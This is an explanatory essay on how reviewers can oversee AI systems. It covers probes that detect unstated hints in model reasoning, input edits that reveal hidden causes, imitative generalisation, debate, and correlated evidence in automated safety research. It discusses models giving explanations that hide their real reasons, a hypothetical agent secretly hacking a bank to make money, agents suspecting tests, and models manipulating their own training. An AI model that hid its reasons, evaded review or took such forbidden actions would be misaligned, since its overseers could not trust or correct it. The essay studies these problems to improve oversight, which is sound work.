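Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent explanation may still be false. Suppose the data-cleaning agent tends to approve changes whose authors sound confident, but always explains its approvals by citing the tests. When questioned, it says that passing tests matter and that it would not approve a change that fails them. Both answers may be true and consistent with its explanation, but neither reveals the effect of the author's tone.

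Claude's two verdicts on the janitor's loan have the same problem. A reviewer who questioned either explanation alone might find no inconsistency, because someone can consistently regard $156,564 as either suspicious or reassuring. The inconsistency appears only when the reviewer compares the two. A reviewer could combine the methods by taking an objection from the run that rejected one version of an application and putting it to the run that approved the other.

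A contradiction doesn't prove that an explanation was false. The model may have changed its answer by chance, or an unclear question may have led it to interpret a word differently. Repeating the question in several fresh runs would help show whether the contradiction was random or persistent.

### Whether internal activity reveals the missing reason

If a factor affects a verdict, it must affect the model's internal activity, even when the written reasoning never mentions it. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether they could detect this effect with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from internal activity.

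In one study, researchers gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without hints. The model's answer without the hint showed whether it would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. The researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes to recognize when the hint had changed the answer.

Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. Given one case in which the hint will change the answer and one in which it won't, a probe ranks them in the wrong order 18% to 35% of the time. The probes are too unreliable to settle an individual case, but they could help a reviewer choose which cases to examine.

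Probes that read the activity after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the full text. The probes had an advantage because they had learned from many labelled examples of these hints, while GPT-5-nano had only a description. A stronger model might close some of the gap, but it couldn't find evidence that isn't in the text.

These probes also estimate only whether a known hint changed an answer, and training them requires examples with and without that hint. Most reviewers have a broader question, and a reviewer of the data-cleaning agent usually doesn't know which factor to look for.

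*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the reviewer's problem by studying odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The original names had apparently led it to assume what the program did without working through the arithmetic.

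The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some trials, it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than when it only read the conversation. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

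The tools usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. A reviewer using such a tool might learn that the agent was processing "unfamiliar date" and "delete row", which the code already shows, but not that it was treating unfamiliar dates as damage.

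Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did. Similarly, models rarely predict their own cruxes better than another model's, so self-knowledge does not seem to make up for what the tools miss.

For now, changing the input is the more dependable way to find the cause when a reviewer can do it. A full investigation of one behaviour cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1–2. A reviewer can rename a variable or change an applicant's ethnicity, but has no simple way to remove some other possible causes, such as an agent's unstated suspicion that someone is testing it. Tools that read internal activity would be most valuable in such cases, but their results would also be hard to check.

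## Writing down what an AI system has learned so that a reviewer can use it

Changing one feature of a case can show whether that feature affects a verdict. This works less well for trained intuition, which may depend on thousands of small patterns that matter only in combination. A reviewer who wants to check or use such knowledge needs it in another form, such as a text. In 2018, an online exchange about a human translator raised doubts about whether anyone could write such a text.

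### The translator who needs whole sentences

Someone who has seen many English phrases with their French translations can translate a new sentence but may be unable to explain how. The only way to use this knowledge is to give the translator a sentence to translate. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits the example to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his plans for supervising AI.

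Christiano proposed that many copies of an assistant answer a large question by splitting it into small ones. He wanted the questions to be small partly for security, because a copy that sees only a fragment is less likely to encounter an argument that manipulates it. This makes translation harder, because a copy that sees only the word "bank" cannot know whether the French should be *banque* (for money) or *rive* (of a river). Christiano proposed to split tasks up anyway and accept worse translations. Eventually the system might know no French and only recommend a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the system learned to use outside sources well, including human experts.

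Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, replied that the problem extended far beyond translation. Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful while keeping the user in control. Wei Dai compared the translator's knowledge to the connection weights of a neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it was trained on. Understanding a request may depend on such knowledge too. People with a shallow grasp of a language often miss ambiguities, so a system built from small, literal steps could misread its instructions without detecting the error. Consulting experts would raise the same dilemma again, because large questions could expose them to manipulation and small ones would miss part of what they know.

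In one of Wei Dai's examples, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano expected any competent system to avoid such an obvious mistake. He granted that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguity, and that people might lack a good explicit account of how to negotiate treaties, make laws or foresee problems five years ahead. But he thought that subtle mistakes by a system that was trying to help would rarely be catastrophic.

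Another participant described an awkward friend who went on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and read from them when stuck. Telling the friend to stop using the slips was much easier than explaining what was wrong with them in a way that would also prevent similar mistakes.

Nobody in the exchange had measured how many tasks depend on knowledge that people can use but not explain. Difficulty in explaining a judgment is a poor guide to whether it can be written down. Hammond's clinicians could not accurately state how they estimated intelligence from inkblots, yet simple equations reproduced their estimates well. Translation has resisted such equations. When a code change just "looks wrong" to a reviewer, the intuition may be like the clinicians' or like a translator's. The only way to find out may be for the reviewer to try writing it down and see whether someone else can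 use what they wrote.

### A text that people can predict with

In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to write down what an AI system could learn from a large body of data so that a reviewer could use it. He called it learning the prior. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, uses an invented case to explain a simplified version, which she describes as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

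Suppose that people have to label photos of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. They have a collection of labelled photos that is too large to learn from, and in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. Some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A neural network trained on the old photos might learn that a white area in the lower half means a husky. People would find that rule absurd, even if they had never heard of huskies. The proposal uses their sense of what is plausible as follows:

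1. A program searches for a text, z, that describes how to label the photos. It might include the claim that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
2. People judge how plausible z is. Then, taking z as given, they judge how likely each known label is for its photo.
3. The program keeps the text with the best combined score.
4. People use this text to label a random sample of the new photos. A model learns to imitate their answers and labels the rest.

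People could not judge every candidate text against every photo, so other models learn to imitate their judgments during the search. But people use the text to decide how a lesson from snowy photos applies to grassy ones, so a model never has to do this on its own.

The score of a text is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here x is a known photo and y is its label. P(z) is the prior, the probability people give to the text z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the label if they accept the text. The sum is over all known photos. By Bayes' rule, the text with the highest score is the one people would consider most probable if they could take in the whole collection.

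For a small example, take ten photos of huskies, all on snow, and two candidate texts. People give the text about wolf-like dogs a prior of 1 in 100 and the text about white areas a prior of 1 in 100,000. With either text, they give each correct label a probability of 90%. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Text | Log prior | Ten photos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −1.1 | −5.7 |
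| A photo with a white lower half shows a husky | −11.5 | −1.1 | −12.6 |

The photos fit both texts equally well, so the sensible text scores higher because of its prior. But this advantage is limited. Suppose that other breeds also look like wolves, so people using the sensible text give the correct labels a probability of only 40%. Its score then falls to −13.8, below the absurd text's score. With 1,000 such photos, the absurd text would score higher even if people using it gave each correct label a probability of 90% and people using the sensible text gave 89%. The prior therefore protects against a bad rule only if the search also finds a sensible text that predicts the labels about as well.

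In the data-cleaning case, the known data could be dropped rows that someone has traced to hospital records. The winning text might include the claim that rows with the day and month reversed usually belong to real patients at one hospital. A reviewer could check this claim and use it to judge the next change.

A simpler approach than imitative generalisation would be to train a system to make predictions and explain them, and to penalize explanations that sound suspicious. In a discussion of imitative generalisation, a defender pointed out that nothing in this training would make the explanations match the system's actual reasoning. Written reasoning has the same problem when it leaves out a hint that the system used. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from the text, so a text that omits something important will score badly.

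However, the text replaces a system's intuition rather than describing it. If a reviewer disagreed with an existing agent, the winning text would not show what that agent had relied on. It would give the reviewer a different basis for a verdict, with premises that someone could inspect.

### When the text is too long, or isn't text

For a realistic task, z might be as long as a library, and Christiano considered one of trillions of words. He answered that nobody would need to read it all, because two AI systems could debate what to predict about a single case, assuming that everything in z is true, and quote only the passages that matter. This method would have the weaknesses of debate, including obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw.

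Searching for the text is also hard because a program can't improve a sentence by making tiny adjustments to numbers, as it can with a neural network. Barnes suggests having people write candidate descriptions, then training a model to propose more like them.

Barnes is more concerned that words may be unable to convey some knowledge efficiently. Explaining how to recognize a breed is probably much harder than showing examples, though pictures in z would help. It is less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold. Christiano had a related worry that people relying on the text would do worse than someone who had practised on the data for years. The translator, for example, may have learned things through years of practice that no grammar book contains.

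One response is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. In Barnes's example, a blind person labelling the photos could manage with working detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, whereas written instructions for processing each pixel would be hopelessly long. The network would supply the part of the skill that nobody can put into words, and the person would still decide how to use it.

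The notes could be wrong. A snow detector mislabelled as a husky detector would predict the old photos just as well. People might catch the error by noticing that white areas alone could activate the detector, without any input from ears or tail. But they would need to be able to follow the network's connections, and Barnes says it is unclear what notes would let a person understand a network well enough.

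*Notes on learning the prior* (2022) reports that Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, thought z would probably end up being a network's weights. The proposal would then depend on the tools for interpreting networks that it was meant to make less necessary. There is a little encouraging evidence about such tools, though it is only an anecdote. OpenAI Microscope is a collection of images showing what parts of vision networks respond to, and according to Barnes, the team behind it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from it. This suggests that pictures can convey some trained intuition that would be hard to put into words.

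### Judging a thousand claims together

Even if people could understand every claim in z, they would struggle to judge whether z as a whole is true. Suppose that z contains 1,000 claims and people are 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 99%. Someone who has judged each claim separately can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

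The search only needs to compare texts, so people could say which of two is more plausible without giving either a number. This is easiest when the texts differ by one claim, but people still need to know how that claim relates to the rest of the text. A claim that follows from the others adds no risk of error, while one that conflicts with them makes the whole text false.

Checking the claims in pairs doesn't solve the problem. *Notes on learning the prior* shows this with an example about a four-sided die, which a slight change makes stronger. Suppose the three claims are that the die will show 1 or 2, 1 or 3, and 1 or 4. Each claim has a probability of 1/2, and any two are both true with a probability of 1/4. All three are true if the die shows 1, which also has a probability of 1/4. If the last claim is changed to "it will show 2 or 3", every single claim and every pair has the same probability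 as before, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could cite the probabilities of the pairs as evidence that all three claims are compatible.

Sorting the claims into separate groups and judging one group at a time may not work, as Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger explained in 2022. Irving imagined changing the sentence about huskies in tiny steps until it became "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence makes almost the same claim as the one before it, but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide them. It remained an open question whether every misleading argument of this kind has a counterargument simple enough for a judge to follow.

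### Five findings and two totals

Reviewers face the same difficulty whenever they combine many findings into one verdict. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that existing methods for supervising AI lack a good way to do this. Their paper is about plans to have AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe, then combine the results into an overall probability.

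In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The risk looks low if the papers are treated as independent. But they may all rely on the same theory of how such models behave. If that theory is wrong, they could all fail together, even though each paper was correct within its stated uncertainty.

The effect can reverse a verdict. Suppose the data-cleaning agent runs five checks for skewed data and its change passes all of them. Two reviewers, Mara and Leo, start at even odds that the change is harmful. They also agree that a harmless change passes each check 90% of the time and a harmful one 30% of the time. Any single pass is therefore three times as likely if the change is harmless.

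Mara treats the checks as independent, so she multiplies five 3s together and gets odds of 243 to 1 that the change is harmless, a probability of 99.6%.

Leo notices that all five checks use the same sample of rows. He thinks there is a 25% chance that a harmful change would damage only the data of a hospital missing from the sample. The checks could not detect this, so each would pass 90% of the time, as for a harmless change. If the hospital is in the sample, a harmful change passes each check only 10% of the time. Leo's average for one check is the same as Mara's (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%), but his total is very different:

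- Five passes from a harmless change: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
- Five passes from a harmful change: 0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.148

The first figure is four times the second, so Leo puts the chance that the change is harmless at 80%. If the hospitals require 95% confidence, Mara approves the change and Leo rejects it. A hundred more passes on the same sample would leave Leo at about 80%, but counting all the dropped rows by hospital would help him far more.

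Leo and Mara differ in a tacit premise about what the checks have in common, which a question about the sample could reveal. A list of their reasons would not show this difference, because both would give the same five findings with the same strength. Fitted weights could again mislead, since each finding would seem to count about a quarter as much for Leo as for Mara.

A debate that narrows to one disputed finding would not help Mara and Leo, because they both accept all five findings. A debater could still treat the independence of the checks as a separate claim and challenge it, which would work here because the shared sample is easy to notice.

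Bowkis and colleagues worry about much larger bodies of research, in which many of the connections are unknown. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods. Three studies can depend on each other even when no two of them do, as with the claims about the die. New connections can also appear suddenly. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

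Prover-estimator debate can at least put an upper limit on the chance that a conclusion fails. In its drug-trial example, if each of the eight positive studies has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of failing, however the errors are related. If the errors were independent, the chance would be about 6%. This limit is safe but crude, and it still relies on someone having judged the 5% correctly.

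Bowkis and colleagues support their case with reasoning and examples, but do not measure how correlated the errors in AI-written studies are. They acknowledge that forecasters and people who assess the safety of other technologies face the same problem, and that diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other may help. They also suggest testing whether AI agents can make good predictions about sets of related events. This would show whether the agents can combine interdependent evidence at all, at least where the answers later become known.

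Relying on fewer studies would make the connections easier to see, but reviewers would then have to trust whoever chose the studies. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that an agent periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of a large collection of studies. A separate agent would read only these new pieces and try to predict the original studies' conclusions. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the score.

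Like the search for z, this proposal rewards a short document for how well it supports predictions. In imitative generalisation, though, people make the predictions and judge whether the text is plausible. A score based on another agent's predictions includes neither safeguard, so human reviewers would have to check the new research separately. A good score would also not show that the original conclusions were right. For example, a summary of Mara and Leo's five checks could let another agent predict every result correctly without mentioning the hospital missing from the sample.
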